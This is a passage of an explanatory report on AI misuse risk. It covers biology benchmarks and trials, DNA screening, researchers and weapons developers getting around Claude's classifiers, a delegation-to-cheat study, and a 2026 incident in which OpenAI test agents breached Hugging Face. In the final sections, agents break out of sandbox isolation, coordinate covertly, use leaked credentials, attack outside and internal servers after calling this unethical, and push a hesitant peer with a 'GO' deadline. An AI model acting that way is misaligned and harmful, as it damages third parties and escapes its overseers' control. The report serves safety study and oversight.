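This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions much better than the 2025 models had. Better advice could therefore raise the success rate even if people's manual skills did not improve. The size of that increase is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

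### Why models do better on paper

Models overtook experts on written tests some time ago. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the best-known example, the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems that SecureBio developed with 57 virologists. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while novices with AI help scored 28%. The latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%.

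The models scored much higher than 28% on their own. The novices may have used older models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that a person who copied out a good model's answers would have done better than one who tried to work with it.

Scale AI, the American company behind the study of novices, nevertheless found that AI helped them a great deal. Novices with AI outperformed people who had only the internet on nearly all the written biology tasks, and beat the experts on several. Nearly 90% reported no meaningful difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study took place entirely on computers, so it measured what people could find and work out, but not what they could make.

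Whoever writes a test question has already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and described them in the correct terms. A beginner at the bench may see only a cloudy dish, and has to recognise that it is a problem, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and then judge whether the advice is sensible. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have spotted the mistakes before wasting a week on them.

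Models also struggle to decide which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the real records of drug and genetics laboratories. In each task, an agent received everything the laboratory knew at some point in a project and had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Both usually understood the earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one.

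The criteria came from what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the model had the necessary knowledge. Unlike an experienced scientist, a beginner usually can't supply that hint, which is a good reason to think AI may currently help experts more than novices. The trial included no experts, so it could not test this.

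OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026 to test models on the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. Existing tests may miss these because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers.

### What a score on a biology test means

Developers still rely heavily on written tests to rate their models. Human trials are slow and expensive, and Hong and colleagues note that the public trials had mostly asked people to plan procedures or find information. Earlier hands-on trials were short or had at most ten participants.

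GPT-6 Astra refused so many questions on OpenAI's test of hazardous biological knowledge that its score was hard to interpret. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released to approved laboratories on 30 October 2026, is the same model set to refuse less, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and scored 78.3%, or 85% if refusals count as correct. The underlying model's knowledge is therefore probably close to OpenAI's warning level of 80%, and much of Astra's lower score came from refusing to answer.

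The meaning of the warning level itself is much less clear. No published experiment shows that a model scoring above 80% helps people succeed in a laboratory while one scoring 70% doesn't. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests measure particular skills and don't fully assess a model's ability to cause biological harm. The tests are useful for comparing one model with the next, but they don't measure how many more people could make a weapon with a model's help.

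Developers have also explained their tests poorly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several reports with a checklist of what an outsider needs to know. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Small differences in how models are tested can affect scores. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the comparison models had not.

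### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release and published a summary on 2 December 2026. The tests covered several versions, including one with no biological safeguards. The model scored about 61% on the virology test, three points higher than GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert average. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor on two of the other knowledge tests.

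Agents based on the model were also good at computational biology. SecureBio asked them to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone, which takes skill but involves only a computer. The version without safeguards achieved between 78% and 107% of the published performance.

In OpenAI's testing, two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for ideas for new biological threats. They began with vague requests, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. According to the system card, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. OpenAI has not published the details because they might draw attention to dangerous ideas, so outsiders cannot check the experts' judgement.

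SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks when the biological classifiers were switched off. With only its own training to make it refuse, the model refused 2.1% of the time. Earlier models had refused every request in the same condition.

The public would not have been exposed to this fault directly, because the versions with full protection refused every time. But if a user gets around the classifiers, or a company turns them off for an approved customer, the model's own refusals are the only protection left. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. That reduced the immediate risk, although the advice might still have worked for the dangerous sequence.

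SecureBio reported the fault on 30 October, four days after it received the model. Before the release, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the same test. The fix shows how valuable outside testing before release can be. The fault also shows how easily a new version can lose its predecessor's protections, since nobody had set out to remove this one.

A perfect score on one set of requests doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on a broader set, an earlier model refused only 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk requests.

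### Checks on DNA orders

The suppliers' checks in SecureBio's test are one of the few points where a biological project must pass an outsider's review. Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial companies. A company that *screens* its orders compares each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and may also check the customer's identity.

In the United States, the government has mainly used research funding to encourage DNA suppliers to screen. A 2024 federal framework was meant to make researchers with federal life-science funding buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, an executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Neither document legally required every company that sells DNA to screen. Funding conditions have little effect on buyers who spend their own money, and these buyers can look for a supplier that doesn't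 screen.

AI could weaken screening even where companies do it. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening software, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. The test did not involve real orders, and a supplier that verifies its customers has a second chance to stop a dangerous order. Still, the scores suggest that comparing sequences won't be enough on its own.

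### Whether machines or contractors could do the work

An attacker who lacks the practical skill might try to have someone else, or a robot, do the laboratory work. Legitimate researchers already do some of this routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the company had a partner laboratory test proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs. The laboratory found evidence that the proteins attached to five different targets. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, agents can increasingly run some biological design work by themselves, and skilled users can test far more designs with them than before.

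OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks made the best-known attempt to automate the bench work as well. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston and had it search for a cheaper way to make a harmless glowing protein. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six months and lowered the cost from $698 to $422 per gram. During the experiments, people only had to prepare and load the materials.

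But Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that people had already chosen the problem, set the limits and decided which part GPT-5 should work on. The largest improvement came when the team gave the model web access and analysis tools and people switched to better biological ingredients at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5.

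The model received results only six times in six months, although each round covered thousands of mixtures. That schedule suits a problem in which all the attempts can run in parallel much better than a long project in which each step depends on the one before. The process also involved no living cells, which are one of the main sources of failure.

Ginkgo has since opened its robots to paying customers. In March 2026 it launched a service that lets scientists describe a procedure in plain language and get an immediate price, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. But in a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, only 1% saw AI delivering value in laboratory work.

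An attacker who lacks laboratory skills can hire a contract laboratory, but this involves a company that keeps records, wants to know who is paying and employs people who may ask what a project is for. Hiring a laboratory therefore adds people who could refuse a dangerous order, unlike replacing a chemical plant's engineers with an AI agent, which removes them. This protection will shrink if laboratories run without staff and accept orders automatically, unless they screen orders as carefully as a suspicious employee would.

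An attacker with enough money could instead buy the robots. Running such equipment alone is one way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology, so OpenAI has an interest in knowing how close its models are to doing so. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, the evaluator Sequitur Research simulated several weeks of laboratory work. According to the system card passage that Turner quotes, the model had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without help once the run started.

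The published description includes no score, so the large improvements that thezvi says Sequitur found are hard to judge. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers have. It could also include only the mistakes its makers thought of. In the 2025 trial, so many people initially failed to measure liquids accurately that the organisers had to add an easier standard on the second day. Robots are good at measuring liquids, but somebody still has to install and calibrate them and notice when they jam. A simulated success is evidence that the model can plan and direct the work, but not that real machines could carry it out in a secret laboratory. For the next few years, they probably could not do so for most attackers, though this is less certain for a state.

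### Scientists who got round Claude's restrictions

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of biological research that it considered potentially dangerous. As far as it knew, no company had published evidence of this kind before. The users were working scientists, some with state support, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. They gained access by disguising their location or going through resellers. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and does not claim that they intended harm.

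Three cases concerned viruses. In one, Claude's classifiers blocked requests for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The requests came through a platform serving dozens of researchers, and its developer had begun sending refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the developer returned within days.

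Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers on the stronger models pushed the researcher onto weaker ones, and Anthropic judges that Claude mostly saved the researcher clerical work. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application about how a family of viruses disables the immune system. The classifiers allowed this because the proposed work was meant to weaken a virus.

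The other two researchers were designing and modifying toxins, mostly for a stated medical purpose. The classifiers hardly interfered, because Anthropic had built them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. One of the two asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in official progress reports.

Unlike the beginners who had a chatbot in the laboratory trial, these researchers already had training and, in some cases, probably the materials. Claude helped them write, plan and analyze faster. That uplift is modest, but people this skilled may need only a little help. It is also hard to detect, because someone developing a vaccine could make the same request.

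Anthropic doesn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably recognise intent in such technical work, so developers should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only to users they have checked.

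GPT-Rosalind-6 is an example of this approach. According to Infobae, OpenAI requires each organisation to show that it has a legitimate purpose and controls who uses the model, and a qualified person has to review the results before they inform experiments. These requirements should keep out anonymous accounts and resellers, but it is less clear that they would stop an established scientist who had a legitimate project and also planned to misuse the results.

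## Who would give the order

An established scientist who secretly wanted to kill thousands of people would be hard to stop, but very few scientists want that. The low value of P(aim), the first term of the risk formula, may have protected the public from deliberate mass killing as much as attackers' lack of skill has.

### The wish and the means

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to release one usually lacks the discipline to learn how. Amodei worries that AI will break this correlation by giving expertise to people who have only the motive.

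Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 10,000 have the skill to cause a mass killing and 10,000 want to cause one. If skill and desire were unrelated, about ten people would have both. If skilled people are only a tenth as likely as others to want to, about one person has both. Now suppose AI gives the skill to a random tenth of the population. The number of able people rises about a hundredfold, to roughly a million, but the number who are both able and willing rises about a thousandfold, from about one to roughly 1,000.

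This assumes that people who want to cause catastrophic harm would make as much use of AI as everyone else. Amodei considers doubt about this assumption the best objection to his view. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes most individual bad actors as disturbed, unpredictable and irrational, and the unskilled ones are those AI might have helped most. Someone who couldn't finish a degree may not follow a chatbot's instructions for months either. But even if only one in a hundred of the 1,000 persisted, the country would still have ten dangerous people instead of one.

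Amodei also acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. The negative correlation between skill and motive may therefore be weaker for organised groups than for loners. If so, making skills easier to acquire would increase the risk from organised groups less than the risk from loners.

### Who would want a catastrophe

In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly everybody has access to many weapons that could destroy the world, but they are all pacifists. In the other, only one such weapon exists and a quarter of the population has access to it, but they are all psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous, although it has fewer weapons.

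Torres (2016) asks in *Agential Risks* who would deliberately press a button that killed everyone. That person would have to accept their own death and want everybody else to die too. This rules out most states and political movements, because they want to live in the world they are trying to change. The Irish Republican Army, for instance, wanted a united Ireland, which it could not have achieved by killing everyone.

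A few kinds of people might still want to wipe out humanity. Some religious extremists believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved, and some radical environmentalists might see human extinction as the only way to save other species. *Negative utilitarians* think morality is about minimising suffering, and a few might conclude that a world without people would be best. Torres considers individuals with private grievances arguably the most numerous group, and thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button. That is a guess, because they may have hated their classmates without hating humanity.

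Motive also affects which weapon a person chooses. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to his victims for years, wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humanity to die out, according to Torres. He might have been interested in a weapon that wrecked the economy, but not in one that killed everybody.

Few people want human extinction, but many more would accept 50 deaths. The Islamic State's 2015 attacks in Paris served the group's political aims and killed 130 people, well above the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. A lack of motive therefore protects much better against extinction than against a catastrophe as the law defines it.

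Even very rare motives become dangerous if enough people have the means. If n people can each cause a disaster, and each has an independent chance q of doing so in a decade, the chance of at least one disaster is

P(disaster) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Torres gives an example in which 500 people each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. Disaster within a decade is then about 99% likely. To keep that risk below 1%, each person's chance would have to be below about 1 in 50,000. With a million buttons, it would have to be below about 1 in 100 million, and no background check is that reliable.

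In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if technology enabled almost anyone to cause catastrophic harm. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly ban all three materials, and nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would soon destroy cities.

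Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. At present, states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has limited means of solving global problems, and people have diverse motives. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves "the apocalyptic residual".

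Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making such scenarios more likely, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Current AI does not make mass destruction nearly as easy as the bomb Bostrom imagines, because a biological attack still needs laboratory work. But the more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still be a threat from the few people willing to use it. A pandemic weapon that only one person in 10,000 could make would still be within reach of about 800,000 people.

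### What terrorists choose

Terrorist groups have mostly avoided the most destructive weapons. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A group under constant police pressure can't risk many failed experiments, and a gun or a vehicle already produces the fear and publicity it wants. Even the September 11 attacks combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism.

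Groups also risk losing their supporters. The Islamic State was willing to commit horrific violence, but an epidemic could kill the people it claimed to fight for.

Better AI would affect these two reasons for restraint differently. A group that avoids biological weapons because they are unreliable could change its mind if a model made them more reliable. Better advice wouldn't sway a group that avoids the weapons because they would kill its own supporters. But Amodei warns that biology may eventually make it possible to target people by ancestry, which would weaken this second reason.

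Terrorists' conservatism suggests that they will use AI to get better at attacks they already know how to carry out. It is no reason to expect them to avoid chatbots, which are cheap and familiar tools. CSIS expects less capable attackers to become modestly more competent, and propaganda, recruitment and fraud to become more effective, but it doesn't expect a sudden turn to superweapons.

Lone attackers may not follow these patterns, because they have no organisation to protect and no supporters to offend. The FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and want to cause its collapse through indiscriminate chaos. Byman and Subrahmanian consider such individuals and apocalyptic cults a greater biological danger than ordinary terrorist groups. They also note that untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics. AI might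 help with logistics but can't do much about stress.

### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

In January 2025 a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. He was the only person who died. Law enforcement described it as the first known case of somebody using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*. Given his training, ChatGPT may have saved him time without giving him an ability he lacked.

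CSIS cites reports of an Indian charge sheet from May 2026, which alleges that the main accused in the November 2025 Delhi bombing used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. The bomb that exploded was in a car, so this research may have concerned a different weapon. Even if the research contributed to the attack, ChatGPT was only one of two sources.

In February 2026, a school shooter in Canada killed several people after allegedly consulting ChatGPT. Breaking Defense does not describe ChatGPT's answers, and a person can carry out a shooting without a chatbot's help.

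These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not how much the chatbots added to the harm. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so some attackers would consult it even if it made no difference. Investigators would need to identify an obstacle that the attacker overcame with its help and could not easily have overcome otherwise.

Organised groups are experimenting with AI too. According to Breaking Defense, the Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools and offers training in person, and its operatives have asked AI for help with bombs and remote-controlled vehicles. A study of Boko Haram in Nigeria found that the group used AI to plan attacks and fix problems with weapons.

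### Whether AI companies neglect conventional violence

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and neglect guns and explosives, which kill thousands of people a year. He wants them to hire experts in conventional weapons, work more closely with the police and limit help with military manuals.

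Brobst contrasts the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. But the Oklahoma City bombers also had military training and thousands of pounds of explosive material, neither of which a chatbot supplies. The comparison shows that a competent attacker can be much deadlier, but it doesn't establish how much of that competence an AI could provide.

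The neglect he describes extends to the law. On a plain reading, the weapons clauses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not cover a model that gave a bomber expert advice about conventional explosives, even if the bomb killed 168 people.

Anthropic has started to address this. In September 2026 it announced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and new tests of how well its models could help develop conventional weapons. It also described six cases of weapons-related misuse, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

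In the most ambitious case, a group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, with one copy of Claude writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid the purpose of its work and split it between sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

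Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so banning its accounts did not take away everything it had gained.

In one of the Russian cases, a small team of freelancers was developing a swarm of attack drones. The software was meant to let a small onboard language model select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. The other Russian case involved buying goods for government and defence customers while concealing where the goods would end up.

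One of the Chinese cases involved software for defending against torpedoes, and another involved software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The user in the second case changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In the third case, a user gathered public information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers.

The people developing weapons already had the relevant expertise and hardware, and the ordinary motives of soldiers, contractors and governments at war or preparing for one. The rarity of disturbed loners therefore offers no protection against them. Claude mainly gave them more labour, without their having to persuade a human engineer to join a missile programme.

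### Asking a machine to cheat

An operator may also order a machine to do something they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first main study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and received one cent for each point they reported. The true total was 35, so reporting a six every time earned an extra 25 cents.

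Some participants reported the results themselves, while others had to use a simple program. The researchers varied how explicitly people had to instruct the program.

| How participants gave the report | What they had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter each result | About 95% |
| Through rules | Tell the program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Through examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data to train the program | About 50% |
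| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those assigned to a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A person who writes "report six when the die shows one" has to acknowledge that they are cheating, but someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the method to the machine.

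The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, and some people may avoid the end of a scale. But the main findings also held for the reported totals, so avoiding the end of the scale can't explain the whole difference.

The researchers then had people write plain-language instructions for either a person or a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, with no clear difference between instructions for people and for machines. In a similar experiment about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

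Humans and models differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, was the most effective remedy. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for the three newer models.

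These rates don't apply to serious harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always cheated at dice when told to, but it refused most of AgentHarm's openly malicious tasks unless it was jailbroken. People would probably also find it much harder to order a killing than to cheat for 25 cents, and an operator who wants to kill doesn't need a vague dial to avoid feeling guilty.

The findings are more relevant to operators who want something legitimate, such as profit or a military victory, and would rather not know how the machine gets it. Köbis and colleagues give the example of a rental pricing program that was marketed as taking every opportunity to raise prices and engaged in unlawful price fixing. Nobody has shown that the same effect occurs when lives are at stake, but operators could be more tempted to leave the method unstated when stating it would incriminate them.

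The difference in obedience also means that replacing four engineers at a chemical plant with one agent could make a dangerous order much more likely to be carried out. Suppose all four engineers would have to obey the order, and each independently did so 40% of the time. The order would then be carried out about 2.6% of the time. An agent as obedient as the models in the die-roll task would carry it out 95% of the time. Real colleagues influence one another, so the 2.6% figure is only an illustration.

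### The operator who does not look

Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to get the remaining tenants out of a building by Friday. The agent has access to the tenants' email addresses and the heating controls. It turns off the heating in January, and an elderly tenant dies. The landlord never mentioned the heating and didn't check what the agent was doing.

The landlord did not order the death, but he chose the goal and the deadline, gave the agent control of the boiler and decided not to supervise it. He could have prevented the death by writing a one-line rule or glancing at the log. Leaving out a precaution is harder to excuse when the precaution takes little effort and the harm it would prevent is severe.

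Criminal law in many countries distinguishes between intending a result, knowingly taking an unjustified risk of it (*recklessness*), and failing to take reasonable care (*negligence*). Common-law courts may also treat a person who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact as if they knew it (*wilful blindness*). How these rules apply to AI agents will depend on the country and the facts, but a landlord who suspected that the agent would make the flats unlivable, and avoided the log for that reason, is more culpable than one who had no reason to expect it.

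The agent's developer may share the responsibility, for example if it advertised the agent as safe for managing buildings, but the landlord still has duties to his tenants. The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to "no meaningful human oversight", but they concern the risks that developers have to manage, so an operator can't use them to escape responsibility by supervising less.

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. For instance, an agent could show the landlord its plan and require him to approve any change to the heating. The researchers also point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An agent's log can preserve the instruction and what followed, while a spoken hint to an employee may leave no trace.

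Operators should also foresee more as incidents become public. Since the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, a company that gives a capable agent hacking tools and a score to maximise can hardly claim that an attack on an outsider was unforeseeable.

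## Harm that no operator ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. This is the best-documented case of AI agents doing harm without orders. OpenAI's staff had not chosen Hugging Face as a target, and they did not connect the attack with their own agents until a week after it ended.

### How a test became an intrusion

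The agents were taking ExploitGym, one of the tests OpenAI later used in rating Astra. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw and prove that it got in by retrieving a *flag*, a piece of data held by the target. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw doesn't allow a working attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

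An internal research model was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part. The research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it.

Each agent was supposed to work alone on a computer without internet access. But all the agents installed software through the same internal service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work, to measure everything the models could do. The test ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products, and without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

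On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another in the shared service, and some of them got onto the internet. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

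OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were at most 3.5% of the total if there were at least 20,000. A developer might not be very worried by misbehaviour in 3.5% of its test runs, but these agents pooled what they found, so one agent's discovery was available to hundreds of others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

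According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also took over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. The incident was serious for Hugging Face, but it came nowhere near causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

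OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

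Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI stopped the test in response to an alert about this activity. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the breach.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

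An early and fairly mild interpretation was that the models had been doing their task. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not have considered their behaviour cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident. He thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out, somewhat cautiously, what it could do.

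Many of the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong, though Carreira may be right that they didn't want to cause damage. Wijk and colleagues found that agents described the attack in their written reasoning as unethical and outside their task. They joined it anyway, because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to trying to find a solution.

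The attack was also pointless. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read in the ExploitGym paper that the scorer also checks *how* an agent got its flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag straight away.

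Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no more authority than it did. Developers usually test refusals by having a person make the harmful request. In this case the pressure came from other copies of the same model, and the agents that refused did not stop the others from continuing.

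The independent investigation was valuable but limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is probably the most important question for understanding catastrophic risk.

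### What people contributed, and what they could have prevented

OpenAI's staff set the goal, included unsolvable tasks, connected the agents to a shared service and left the monitors off. They had also trained the model in a way that made this behaviour more likely. During one training run that contributed to it, complex cheating became more common, and the training then rewarded it. The agents themselves started communicating, picked Hugging Face as a target, found ways in and continued after recognising that they had no permission.

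OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reported, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Staff had several chances to act on it:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team saw it, but incident leaders did not grasp its significance |
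| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Signs that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems | Stopped ExploitGym and began a wider investigation |

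Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes this as missing some warning signs and failing to act on others. The June decision is the hardest to defend, because the responders had already linked the activity to the right test. Still, they knew much less than readers of the later report do. They saw agents misusing an internal service, which looks like a problem for the people who run it, and another company would not have been the obvious next victim.

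After the incident, OpenAI tested how much its missing safeguards would have helped. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because the company had by then used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so a monitor from June might have done worse.

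OpenAI had a good reason for turning off some of the safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. But it could have measured their full ability and still monitored them, because a monitor that alerts a person when an agent leaves its test environment doesn't affect how well the agent does inside it.

Saying that no one ordered the harm addresses only the aim, one of the five conditions for harm. People still controlled much of the access and could interrupt the agents. Without having to predict an attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, given agents a way to report a broken task and stop, or ended the run in June.

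Since then, OpenAI has required staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert was false. That would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but only if an alert had gone off.

### Anthropic's tests and an agent with a grudge

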